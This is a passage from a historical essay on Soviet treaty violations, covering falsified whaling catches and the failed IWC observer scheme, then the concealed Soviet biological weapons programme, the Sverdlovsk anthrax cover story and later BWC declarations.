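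The Soviet delegation mildly favoured conservation until the committee's first results appeared, then joined Japan in objecting to almost every proposal to reduce catches. A 20% share of 4,500 blue whale units would have left its four fleets with an average of 225 units each.

### Why no government made a formal accusation

Each government reported only its own infractions to the IWC, which had no procedure for reporting another country's. The whaling countries strongly resisted any change that would have allowed observations from others. Delegates talked about Soviet violations in the corridors, and Holt recalls that some accounts reached the unpublished reports of the IWC's committees. Few appeared in the final reports.

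A government could gain credit from its own reports. The chairman's report on the 1958 meeting recorded that the Soviet Union had taken fewer undersized whales than in the previous season, and attributed this to the larger number of catcher boats, which let gunners choose their targets more carefully. According to a secret Soviet report, the Slava fleet spent months that season among large groups of humpbacks near the Balleny Islands and in the Ross Sea, and killed animals of every size, including calves.

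But the lack of a procedure does not fully explain the silence, since delegations could evidently produce evidence against an outsider when they wanted to. In the mid-1950s the Japanese delegation presented the IWC with documents proving illegal catches by the Olympic Challenger, a factory ship owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. The ship was registered in Panama, and the company that ran it was based in Uruguay, which did not belong to the IWC.

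Accusing a member was riskier, because the member might leave. The Norwegians made their accusations only in meetings at home because they feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw from its agreements. This fear was realistic, because Norway and the Netherlands had themselves left the convention for a few years during the dispute over national quotas. A member that stayed could also escape a decision it disliked by objecting within 90 days. Norway had less to lose than it thought, since the Soviet fleets were already ignoring the limits it hoped to preserve. But even people who were sure that the Soviet Union was cheating had little idea how much.

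Other whaling nations also had reasons to prefer weak controls. Dutch scientists consistently rejected any assessment that showed a decline, and the Dutch government delayed the division of quotas for years over a share that its one fleet proved unable to catch. Norwegian whalers suspected Japanese crews of taking undersized whales. Many years later Alexei Yablokov, the Russian scientist who made the Soviet fraud public, told Holt that Japanese colleagues had unofficially described large-scale falsification by Japan's fleets and that Soviet officials had known about it. If so, each country could have embarrassed the other, so both had a reason to keep quiet.

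The IWC could discuss violations as long as nobody had to name a country. In 1964 its Scientific Committee complained that the reported lengths of too many whales, especially sperm whales, were at or just above the legal minimum. The following year the IWC declared that it had "massive evidence" of whalers breaking the sperm whale length limit on a large scale. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, found no indication in the IWC's report of who was responsible or what the evidence was. Others had noticed that Japan and some other countries obtained suspiciously little oil per whale, which suggested that the whales were small. The IWC took no action.

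### From Norway's proposal to the first observers

Soviet scientists recognized early that foreign observers would reduce the fleets' catch. In their secret report on the 1961–62 season, those aboard the Sovetskaya Rossiya cited an estimate from a whaling meeting in Moscow that "60% of whales killed by the Soviet whaling fleets in the Antarctic represented violations". They expected that under international inspection the fleets would lose all of this catch and would no longer take any humpbacks. Humpbacks made up 43% of the whales their fleet killed that season.

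Norway had proposed observers in 1954, but for procedural reasons the subject did not reach the IWC's agenda until 1957. The Soviet Union rarely opposed the idea outright. Instead it set conditions, which changed as the talks went on:

| Period | Soviet condition | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–61 | All countries whaling in the Antarctic must first belong to the convention | Norway and the Netherlands were outside it, and the Soviet Union stayed away from the talks |
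| Before the 1962 quota agreement | Observers on Soviet ships must come from communist countries | The agreement on observers signed in 1963 contained no such rule |
| After June 1962 | All five whaling governments must first ratify the new quota agreement | Ratification took another year |
| 1964 | The other countries must first agree to revise the quotas to Soviet satisfaction | Japan refused to discuss quotas first |
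| 1965 | Quotas and observers must also cover land stations that catch Antarctic whales, and the quotas must still change | The meeting ended without a solution |
| 1966–67 | One scheme must cover both ships and land stations | Other delegations wanted to deal with them separately, and the IWC postponed the matter |

In 1963 the scheme looked close to starting. On 28 October Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*. Every country with a fleet in the Antarctic could nominate one observer for each foreign fleet, so Norway could have had an observer on each of the four Soviet factory ships. The IWC would appoint the observers and pay them £750 a season. They would have had free access to the ship's operations and catch records and could have reported a serious violation to the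 IWC at once, but they would have had no power to interfere with the hunt.

The agreement would take effect only when all five governments had formally accepted it, so any one of them could block it by doing nothing. The governments had also tied it to the 1962 quota agreement, and it expired with that agreement after the 1965–66 season, before any observer had sailed. In the 1964–65 season alone, Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 1,018 blue whales and 350 right whales, both of which were protected.

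Japan shared responsibility for the deadlock. It had spent heavily on British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets, mainly to obtain their quotas, and dividing the quotas again would have put that investment at risk. In 1964 it refused to discuss quotas until everyone had accepted the rules for observers and a voluntary catch limit. The Soviet Union insisted on discussing quotas first. Each government could therefore claim to support observers while blaming the other for the delay.

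Ivashchenko and Clapham are not certain whether the Soviet Union wanted a bigger quota or was using the demand to keep observers away, though they think the second more likely. Later events support their view. In 1966 the whaling countries raised the Soviet share from 20% to 30.5%, which should have removed the main obstacle, but the IWC did not accept the observer scheme until 1971, and it came into operation in 1972. Some of the delay came from the IWC's slow process for amending its rules and from a disagreement about land stations that involved several delegations.

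### What the observers changed and what they missed

The observers probably helped to end the large-scale Soviet fraud. Soviet scientists had predicted that inspection would have a large effect, and illegal catches had begun only after the Norwegians left the Slava. But much else changed at about the same time. The IWC replaced the BWU with separate quotas for each species and lowered the minimum length for sperm whales, while whales had become scarce. Four of the last five Soviet fleets stopped whaling between 1975 and 1979. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the improvement the observers caused.

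Japan's figures present the same difficulty. From 1960 to 1971, its fleets in the Southern Hemisphere reported that 98% of the female sperm whales they killed were longer than 11.5 metres. From 1972 to 1979, the figure was 9%. Clapham and Ivashchenko attribute the drop to the observers, because their presence made cheating much harder. However, killing a 10.5-metre female also became legal in 1972, so crews no longer had any reason to exaggerate the length of one.

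The scheme's first summer in the North Pacific is a clearer test of what observers could miss. Japan and the Soviet Union exchanged observers there, and each government paid its own. Two Japanese observers served on the Dalniy Vostok and the Vladivostok from June to September 1972. One had been a government supervisor on Japanese factory ships and the other an officer on one, so both knew how such ships operated. Together they reported eight undersized fin and sei whales and no serious violations.

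The two fleets' own scientific report, however, recorded 17 blue whales killed between 17 July and 13 September, five of them on one day, as Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found in *New data on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific*. The IWC had protected the species in the North Pacific since 1966. Soviet whalers had killed only seven there in 1971, when no foreign observers were on board, so in this case the observer scheme did not reduce the illegal catch.

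Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* explains how crews could hide a whale about 20 metres long from an observer on board. Factory ships worked around the clock, so even a conscientious observer could not watch all the time. If a catcher boat had killed a forbidden animal, it radioed ahead to the factory ship, whose crew then had to keep the observer indoors for about half an hour while workers cut up the carcass. In 1972, a crewman gave a party for his absent wife's birthday, with plenty of vodka, while others hauled a blue whale on deck.

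Other observers seem to have known about the false reporting. Clapham told the magazine that crews often recorded three undersized whales as two larger ones, and that the Japanese observer would ask for the "score" and be told "3-2". *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, by Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues, discusses evidence from the former Soviet whale scientist Yuri Mikhalev and two co-authors that illegal whaling and false reporting continued well after 1972 with the observers' complicity. The total extent is unknown, and in 2009 Brownell and colleagues were still proposing a search for enough surviving records to measure it.

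Japan had a commercial reason to be lenient, because it was buying whale meat at sea from the Soviet fleets. An observer who stopped an illegal catch might have reduced his own country's supply. A strict report could also have prompted Soviet observers to be equally strict on Japanese ships. Brownell and colleagues consider it a major failing of the scheme that observers came only from countries that had agreed to exchange them and had an interest in the whaling they were supposed to check.

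The 1963 agreement allowed only countries with active Antarctic fleets to nominate observers, so it would not have solved this problem permanently. But Norway still had four fleets there in 1964–65 and could have sent observers who had no stake in the Soviet-Japanese meat trade. Britain and the Netherlands had stopped whaling there by then, and the longer the negotiations lasted, the fewer countries could have sent observers.

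## The Soviet biological weapons programme from 1971 to 1989: what was hidden and how

Until 1986, Soviet officials hid the biological weapons programme through secrecy, a civilian cover story and denials. Unlike the Soviet whaling officials who falsified their forms, they had no regular declarations to falsify. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, did not require such declarations, and its parties agreed to exchange them only in 1986.

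### What the convention banned and what negotiators cut

The United States announced on 25 November 1969 that it was giving up offensive biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given them up, proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, although negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971. It then settled the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) recounts that the two countries deleted two key parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification.

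The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Whether a stock of microbes is legal depends on its purpose, since parties may hold dangerous ones for protective or other peaceful reasons, such as testing vaccines. An inspector who found anthrax in a laboratory would therefore have to establish what the staff intended to do with it, but the convention did not provide for inspections. It also did not ban research, so a government could pass off the early stages of weapons work as science or defence. A party that suspected a violation could consult the accused government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

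The convention took effect in March 1975, making the Soviet programme illegal. But the Soviet government did not have to list its laboratories or report each year on its compliance, so for more than a decade it could violate the treaty without filing a false report.

### Four organisations and a civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg dates the programme's major expansion to the end of 1971, when the Central Committee approved it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. By either account, the leadership decided to expand the programme before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, so it did not sign in good faith.

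The new programme was meant to use genetic engineering to make microbes more useful to the military than natural ones. Its four main parts were the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation. Together they had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, as well as a military test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Leitenberg writes that a directorate of the General Staff, senior officials of the commission for military industry and a small group of scientists at the top of the Academy of Sciences kept the programme going.

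*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes Biopreparat's official civilian purpose as a cover story. The story was easy to believe because vaccine makers also employ microbiologists and need sealed laboratories, and the Soviet Union had a defensive programme, codenamed Problem 5, against dangerous diseases. A civilian institute could probably also attract good scientists more easily than a military one. In 1975 Vladimir Pasechnik, then 38, was offered his own institute to head in Leningrad, his native city. The Spectator (1993) calls this an unusual honour even for an accomplished scientist.

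Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions. They learned some details from military colleagues, at work or while relaxing. This is one reason historians know much more about the laboratories than about who ordered what.

Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight production plants that stood ready to make thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war with the United States. A stand-by plant need not contain anything illegal in peacetime, so an inspector might have found only idle equipment whose purpose could be disputed. The military also kept some stocks, which would have been harder to explain.

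General Soviet secrecy also helped hide the programme. For years the government withheld even ordinary health statistics, so its silence about an unusual illness was not suspicious in itself.

### Why the leadership broke the treaty

The documents that would explain the decision remain classified. According to Zilinskas, the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Explanations therefore depend on people who worked some way below those who made the decision.

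The military wanted the weapons, and the stand-by plants show that planners had a war with the United States in mind. Yet the aircraft needed to deliver the weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been China and NATO forces in and around Europe. He found no evidence of the intercontinental missile warhead that other writers have reported.

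Soviet biologists had their own reasons to support the programme. Their field lagged behind the West, and Zilinskas argues that they chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. A biologist could get a modern laboratory by promising a weapon, much as whaling crews earned bonuses by killing protected whales. This helps to explain why the programme had able advocates and why it expanded when it did, but the programme also needed someone in the military who wanted the weapons.

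Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the United States had stopped. They were hiding their own programme in civilian institutes and could easily imagine an American one, and the treaty gave them no way to check. But the Soviet programme began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. If they feared secret American work, they also had good reason to keep on-site verification in the treaty.

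American agencies gave Moscow a more specific reason for doubt. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. If Leitenberg's date is right, the Soviet decision followed within months, so the false claims could have influenced it.

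Leitenberg concludes that Soviet officials did not believe the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the claims that it had one, and Soviet intelligence never found a site where the work might have been taking place. He also interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the Soviet programme. The interviews are probably stronger evidence than the papers, which begin fifteen years after the 1971 decision on the programme, when officials had little need to discuss its origins. The omission from the papers is still some evidence, because from November 1986 officials were discussing whether to destroy the Soviet stockpile, and anyone who believed in a secret American programme had an obvious reason to mention it.

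The United States seems to have influenced the Soviet programme through what it published. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a precedent in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly released technical details of its weapons.

The treaty did little to raise the risk of exposure, and it also made a secret arsenal more valuable because other states had given up theirs.

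### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the tainted-meat story

In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax, a disease mainly of livestock, in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million about 1,450 kilometres east of Moscow. Hospitals admitted the first patients on 4 April and the last on 19 May. Soviet physicians later counted 96 cases and 64 deaths, while The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* gives 68 deaths.

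In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report, and early in 1980 it described an explosion at a military installation in Sverdlovsk and about a thousand deaths. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the American response through declassified documents. In October 1979 the CIA thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons facility. As more reports appeared, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a base called Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city.

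In mid-March 1980 the US embassy asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry to explain the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Leaks from the White House turned the question into a public accusation before the ministry answered. Within days of the request, the ministry replied that livestock had caught anthrax naturally and that people had then eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. This was not a required treaty report, but it was a false declaration to another party to the treaty.

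Two Soviet physicians published the meat explanation in a medical journal in May 1980 without mentioning any deaths. Foreigners who asked for more information over the next six years got almost nothing.

In 1980 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, advised the US government on the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. He met some of the Soviet physicians in Moscow in August 1986. In April 1988 three senior Soviet health officials travelled to the United States and presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson (1988) describes this account in detail in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

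The officials blamed the outbreak on a 29-tonne batch of improperly sterilised bone meal from a meat-processing plant 15 kilometres south-east of the city. It went on sale as animal feed on 25 March, and the first animal fell ill on 29 March. Owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. On 8 April a ceramics factory in the south of the city received cattle carcasses, at least one of them infected, and its workers made up almost a third of the intestinal cases. The officials said that investigators had found contaminated meat in patients' refrigerators. They showed colour autopsy photographs of damaged intestines and said that nobody had caught the disease by inhaling it.

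Meselson judged the account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. Anthrax was common among the region's livestock, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968, and contaminated bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in and around Ohio in 1952. In 1927, 27 people in the Soviet city of Yaroslavl had died of anthrax, probably after eating infected sausage. Doctors could not reliably tell from symptoms alone whether a patient had eaten the bacteria or breathed them in. An American scientist who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May had noticed nothing unusual.

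The American explanation had weaknesses too. Experts believed people who inhaled anthrax would fall ill within days, yet new cases had appeared for more than six weeks. Analysts therefore proposed that an airborne release had killed the first victims and meat from infected cattle had killed the later ones. But their sources, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and Meselson thought this cast doubt on the sources. The same agencies had accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and the yellow samples scientists examined had turned out to be bee droppings. Most of the evidence on Sverdlovsk was classified, so outsiders could not test it.

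After one visit, Meselson privately told the US Embassy in Moscow that the Soviet explanation was plausible, but that whether it was true was another question. He was less guarded in the 1988 article, where he relied on the Soviet physicians' accounts to reject several American claims. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

Soviet officials falsely blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax epidemic. Their account was hard to fault because much of it was true and only they held the records that could expose it. People and livestock had died of anthrax. On 18 April, health officials had printed 20,000 leaflets warning residents against privately sold meat, one of which Meselson reproduced. Genuine autopsy photographs could also mislead if the speakers chose which organs to show.

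### How a map of the victims refuted the story

After the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, blamed the military for the anthrax outbreak. He had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region when it happened in 1979. Meselson then received permission to take a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The researchers interviewed survivors, studied health records and examined autopsy slides of tissue from between the victims' lungs, which showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

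The team also worked out where each victim had lived and worked, and published the result in Science as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone from the military base to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line. The zone ran parallel to a northerly wind that had prevailed shortly before the outbreak. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the base.

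Infected meat could hardly have produced this pattern. Buyers would have carried it home from the markets in all directions, and a single delivery to the ceramics factory could explain only one cluster. If meat had been the source, the animals would also have fallen ill before the people, but the researchers concluded that both had inhaled the spores at nearly the same time. The American analysts had not needed a second wave of infection from meat to explain the long run of cases, because rediscovered studies from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms.

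Soviet officials had revealed part of the pattern in 1988, when they said that about 70% of the patients lived in southern Sverdlovsk and nearby suburbs. The ceramics factory, which had a large cluster of cases, turned out to lie in the path of the wind. An outside epidemiologist with the victims' addresses and a weather record could probably have refuted the story years earlier, but no outsider had the addresses.

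The study established where the anthrax came from, but not what the base had been doing with it. Meselson estimated that so little had escaped that it might have come from the defensive research the convention allows. American specialists thought far more had escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that the base had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People involved in the Soviet programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent of the production plant. According to Wampler and Blanton, production at Sverdlovsk had to stop after the accident, and the Soviet Union set up a replacement at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

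### What states agreed to declare from 1987

In 1986, six years into the argument over Sverdlovsk, Western governments differed in what they would say publicly about Soviet compliance. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, published that year, describes an offensive programme that the United States had monitored for decades. In November, a British minister told Parliament that Britain had "no conclusive evidence" of a violation (Hansard, *Biological and Toxic Weapons Convention*).

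In September 1986 the parties to the BWC had met to review the treaty and agreed to exchange information every year, in order to reduce doubts and suspicions about one another. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *История и действие мер укрепления доверия* (2022), a history by the convention's small secretariat, lists the four original confidence-building measures (CBMs):

- Measure A covered research centres and laboratories that met the highest safety standards for dangerous microbes, or that specialised in permitted work directly related to the convention. States had to give their names, locations and general activities.
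- Measure B covered outbreaks of disease that were unusual in type, development, place or time.
- Measure C concerned the publication of relevant research.
- Measure D concerned contacts between scientists.

Experts from 39 countries worked out the details of the exchange of declarations in the spring of 1987. The first declarations were due by 15 October of that year, and later ones by 15 April each year, covering the previous calendar year. The UN's disarmament department would forward every declaration to the parties unchanged, and nobody would check the contents. The parties had not clearly agreed to pay for the forwarding. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention by Confidence-building Measures* (Geissler, 1990) treats the exchange as voluntary.

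The measures had gaps that suited the Soviet programme. A stand-by factory did not clearly count as a research centre or a laboratory. The parties did not add forms for declaring vaccine plants or past weapons programmes (Form F) until 1991. Measure B did not cover the Sverdlovsk outbreak because each declaration covered only the previous year.

The Soviet delegation had helped create this system. At the 1986 conference, it offered to declare hazardous facilities and invited American delegates to visit Soviet laboratories. Two months later, according to Leitenberg, officials in Moscow began to discuss their own programme under the name "Special Problems". They proposed to destroy the stockpile but keep the rest of the programme.

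### The first Soviet declarations

The Soviet government submitted its first declaration in October 1987. The US State Department's cable to its embassy in Moscow, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), names the two military institutes on the Soviet list, both described as specialising in biological defence. One had branches in four places. The table compares these entries with the nine main offensive facilities of the 1980s that Zilinskas identified.

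| Site | In the Soviet declaration, according to the cable | In Zilinskas's list |
|---|---|---|
| Kirov | Branch of the military microbiology institute | Offensive, Ministry of Defence |
| Sverdlovsk | Branch of the same institute | Offensive, Ministry of Defence |
| Zagorsk | Branch of the same institute | Offensive, Ministry of Defence |
| Aral Sea | Branch of the same institute, at Aralsk | Offensive test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island |
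| Leningrad, military medicine | Separate military institute | Not listed |
| Five Biopreparat sites | Not mentioned in the cable | Offensive |

The Soviet government therefore seems to have declared all four of the main military sites. (Aralsk-7 was the code name of the island test site, though the declared branch may have been its base on the mainland.) It falsified the declaration by describing the sites as defensive. Hiding the buildings in Sverdlovsk, at least, would have achieved little, because American newspapers had reported a suspected weapons facility there even before 1979.

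Meselson's 1988 article reports the Soviet claim that the Sverdlovsk branch studied how diseases of military importance spread and that it held no pathogens. If Zilinskas is right that the site was still part of the offensive programme in the 1980s, the stated purpose was false. The statement about pathogens is harder to judge. Anthrax had certainly been there in 1979, but production had since moved, and the laboratories could in principle have been free of pathogens by 1987.

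Evidence of omissions is weaker. The cable mentions the two military institutes as part of a longer list, so we cannot tell from it whether the list included any Biopreparat institutes. In February 1991, President George Bush reported to Congress that the Soviet declaration omitted some facilities that the United States believed to be part of the offensive programme, but he did not name them. Meselson quotes the report in a newsletter issue that de Jonge Oudraat (1991) introduced in *Note from the Editor*. The CBMs covered only certain kinds of laboratory, so a missing site was not necessarily a falsification. But a Biopreparat laboratory that met the highest safety standards belonged on the list, whatever its cover story.

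The declarations did at least give other governments something to ask about. In July 1988 the State Department requested maps or coordinates for the military microbiology institute's branches, because a street address did not show whether the Sverdlovsk branch was in or near Compound 19. In August a Soviet diplomat provided information on the location and a 21-page paper on the outbreak, but said his government had no obligation to provide either. The US Embassy in Moscow's *Soviets Provide More Info on Sverdlovsk* (1988) reports that he also complained about the American declaration, which had arrived two months late and, he said, did not show the full extent of the research that outside laboratories were doing for the Pentagon. His complaint about the delay was justified, and he contrasted it with what he called his own government's conscientious fulfilment of its obligations.

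In December 1988 Soviet officials corrected the location they had given for the Sverdlovsk site, and the following May the Americans asked for further clarification, according to the US State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989). The cable does not explain what the correction changed, and the correction may have been honest. The Americans also proposed that both sides exchange lists of the scientific papers their declared facilities had published in 1988. Such lists might have helped show what declared laboratories were doing, but could not have revealed undeclared ones.

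The US National Academy of Sciences sent a delegation to the declared military medicine institute in Leningrad on 7 October 1989 (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). Pasechnik's institute, one of the five Biopreparat sites on Zilinskas's list, was in the same city. Pasechnik defected to Britain later that month and began to describe the programme from the inside. In December, officials in Moscow considered what to tell foreigners about Sverdlovsk. An internal memorandum of 19 December, which Hoffman published, records their decision to keep blaming natural causes, although it also contains a hint that the military base was involved.

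## Defectors, denials and partial admissions: Soviet and Russian biological declarations since 1989

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders continued to deny that it existed until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed, but Russia has never given a full account of it or opened its main military laboratories. The United States maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, and Russia makes similar accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no inspectors who could check either claim.

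### What to tell the foreigners

Pasechnik told British officials that Biopreparat was enormous and was developing new, genetically engineered microbes. Britain quietly passed this on to the United States. President George Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on 2–3 December 1989 but did not raise the matter. The Berlin Wall had fallen less than a month before, and the two men had the future of Germany to discuss.

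Soviet officials realised how much Pasechnik could reveal and prepared for questions. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, kept papers from their discussions, and Hoffman later obtained and published some of them. In December the officials had decided to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a slightly more open draft resolution, which proposed telling Western governments that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States about this and other biological weapons questions.

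The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected on 10 January, writing that there had been no accident at the military compound. He also opposed exchanging information with the Americans because it would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, since an exchange would have supported the claims if they had been true.

The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the passage was removed from the resolution. Katayev and another Central Committee staff member complained that Karpov should not have circulated the draft at all, because he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

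Earlier false statements had become a reason to make new ones. The Foreign Ministry wanted to concede only that Sverdlovsk was worth investigating, but even that would have raised the question of why the government had blamed infected meat for ten years. The Soviet Union could not revise its claim to have no biological weapons without admitting that it had broken the treaty, whereas a state that has under-reported its emissions can correct the figure and call it a revision.

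### The protest of 14 May 1990

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest, saying their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but the May date is more reliable. Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, took detailed notes when the ambassadors came to see him, and the Soviet leadership reacted the following day.

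At Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to him and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, about the programme on 15 May. Hoffman describes Zaikov's account as very selective, and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to their president as well as to the outside world. Zaikov had an obvious reason to play the matter down because he was in charge of the industry concerned.

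It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before this letter. Leitenberg is certain from the Soviet documents that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to Bush, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher and the US secretary of state, James Baker. But Leitenberg also writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. These findings are compatible, because after 15 May 1990 Gorbachev knew enough for his denials to be deliberate but may not have known the programme's full extent.

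A head of government's assurance may not settle a doubt about a declaration. Even if sincere, it is only as reliable as the leader's own information, which may come from the people who run the programme.

Two days after Zaikov's letter, Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk, a town north-east of Moscow where the military had its virus laboratory, one of the main sites of the offensive programme. In the car Baker brought up biological weapons and gave him a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze answering that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Shevardnadze was one of the letter's two addressees, and his own ministry had proposed more openness about Sverdlovsk in January.

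Bush spoke to Gorbachev privately about the programme at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. On 27 and 30 July officials met in Zaikov's office to write the reply. Shevardnadze delivered it on 1 August: "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs he alluded to an unpleasant story that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that "lying is always unproductive".

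The sentence may have been intended to be narrowly true. In 1986 officials had proposed destroying the stockpile and keeping the rest of the programme, and Leitenberg thinks the destruction began only in late 1989. If it had finished by August 1990, Shevardnadze could have meant that the stores were empty. However, Leitenberg also refers to stocks that still existed in 1990. By then the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them. The convention bans development as well as stockpiling, so empty stores would not have made the Soviet Union compliant.

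British and American leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Gorbachev was losing control and was in a poor position to confront the armed forces. The Warsaw Pact was breaking up, Moscow was short of food, the Baltic republics and Georgia were demanding independence, and he had turned to the Kremlin's hardliners for support.

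Pasechnik had exposed the programme to the two Western governments that mattered most, but they complained in private and went on negotiating about other things, so the Soviet Union faced very few consequences for refusing.

### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, British and American experts first visited the Soviet biological weapons complex in January 1991, eight months after the protest. They left more suspicious than before that a massive programme existed.

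The visits strengthened the case against the Soviet Union but did not settle it. Because the legality of a laboratory's work depends on its purpose, the hosts could offer a civilian explanation for almost anything the visitors saw, and there was no agreed test for proving it wrong. Eight months was also long enough for the hosts to remove cultures and documents that would have been harder to explain.

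Nor did the visits reach the whole programme. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories remained closed.

The experts also represented two governments that had already accused the Soviet Union. The BWC had no inspectorate to publish findings that other parties would take seriously, so the visits mainly informed London and Washington. The Soviet government could still tell other countries that it had allowed the visits and that nobody had found a weapon.

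The visitors could compare their hosts' explanations with Pasechnik's account, whereas Meselson had no such source when he judged the Soviet explanation of Sverdlovsk plausible.

### Yeltsin's admission and Russia's Form F

Yeltsin took over from Gorbachev at the start of 1992. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced him to admit publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March 1992. The U.S. Department of State's annual review, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), dates the announcement to 11 April 1992. If the programme ran until March, every Soviet declaration since 1987 covered a period in which the state was violating the convention.

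The announcement came four days before that year's declarations were due under the BWC's confidence-building measures (CBMs). That round was the first to include Form F, which covers past programmes. Russia acknowledged the Soviet offensive programme, which no Soviet declaration had done, but did not describe it fully. The State Department calls the acknowledgement incomplete and Russia's later declarations incomplete and misleading.

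A full account would have covered dozens of facilities, the stand-by production plants and the 13 tested agents. The State Department complains that Russia has given no evidence that it dismantled the programme or ended its key activities. It also says that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old Soviet programme. Insiders who might correct the official account therefore risk prosecution, which matters more because an insider first exposed the programme.

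Such a partial admission helped those who wanted to protect the remaining secrets. It gave away little, because Britain and the United States already knew that the programme existed. It also set the programme's end date at March 1992, so anyone who accused Russia of a later violation would need fresh evidence. Pasechnik had left more than two years before that date and could not say what had happened since.

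Questions continued after the admission. Yeltsin promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither. He seems to have thought a decree would be enough, and he kept the military officials who had advised him in January 1992 to continue the programme. More people then defected from it, and Britain and the United States declared that it was still running in September.

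### The Trilateral Statement

Britain, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow the same month. Russia committed to allowing access to its Defence Ministry's biological facilities, the sites outsiders knew least about.

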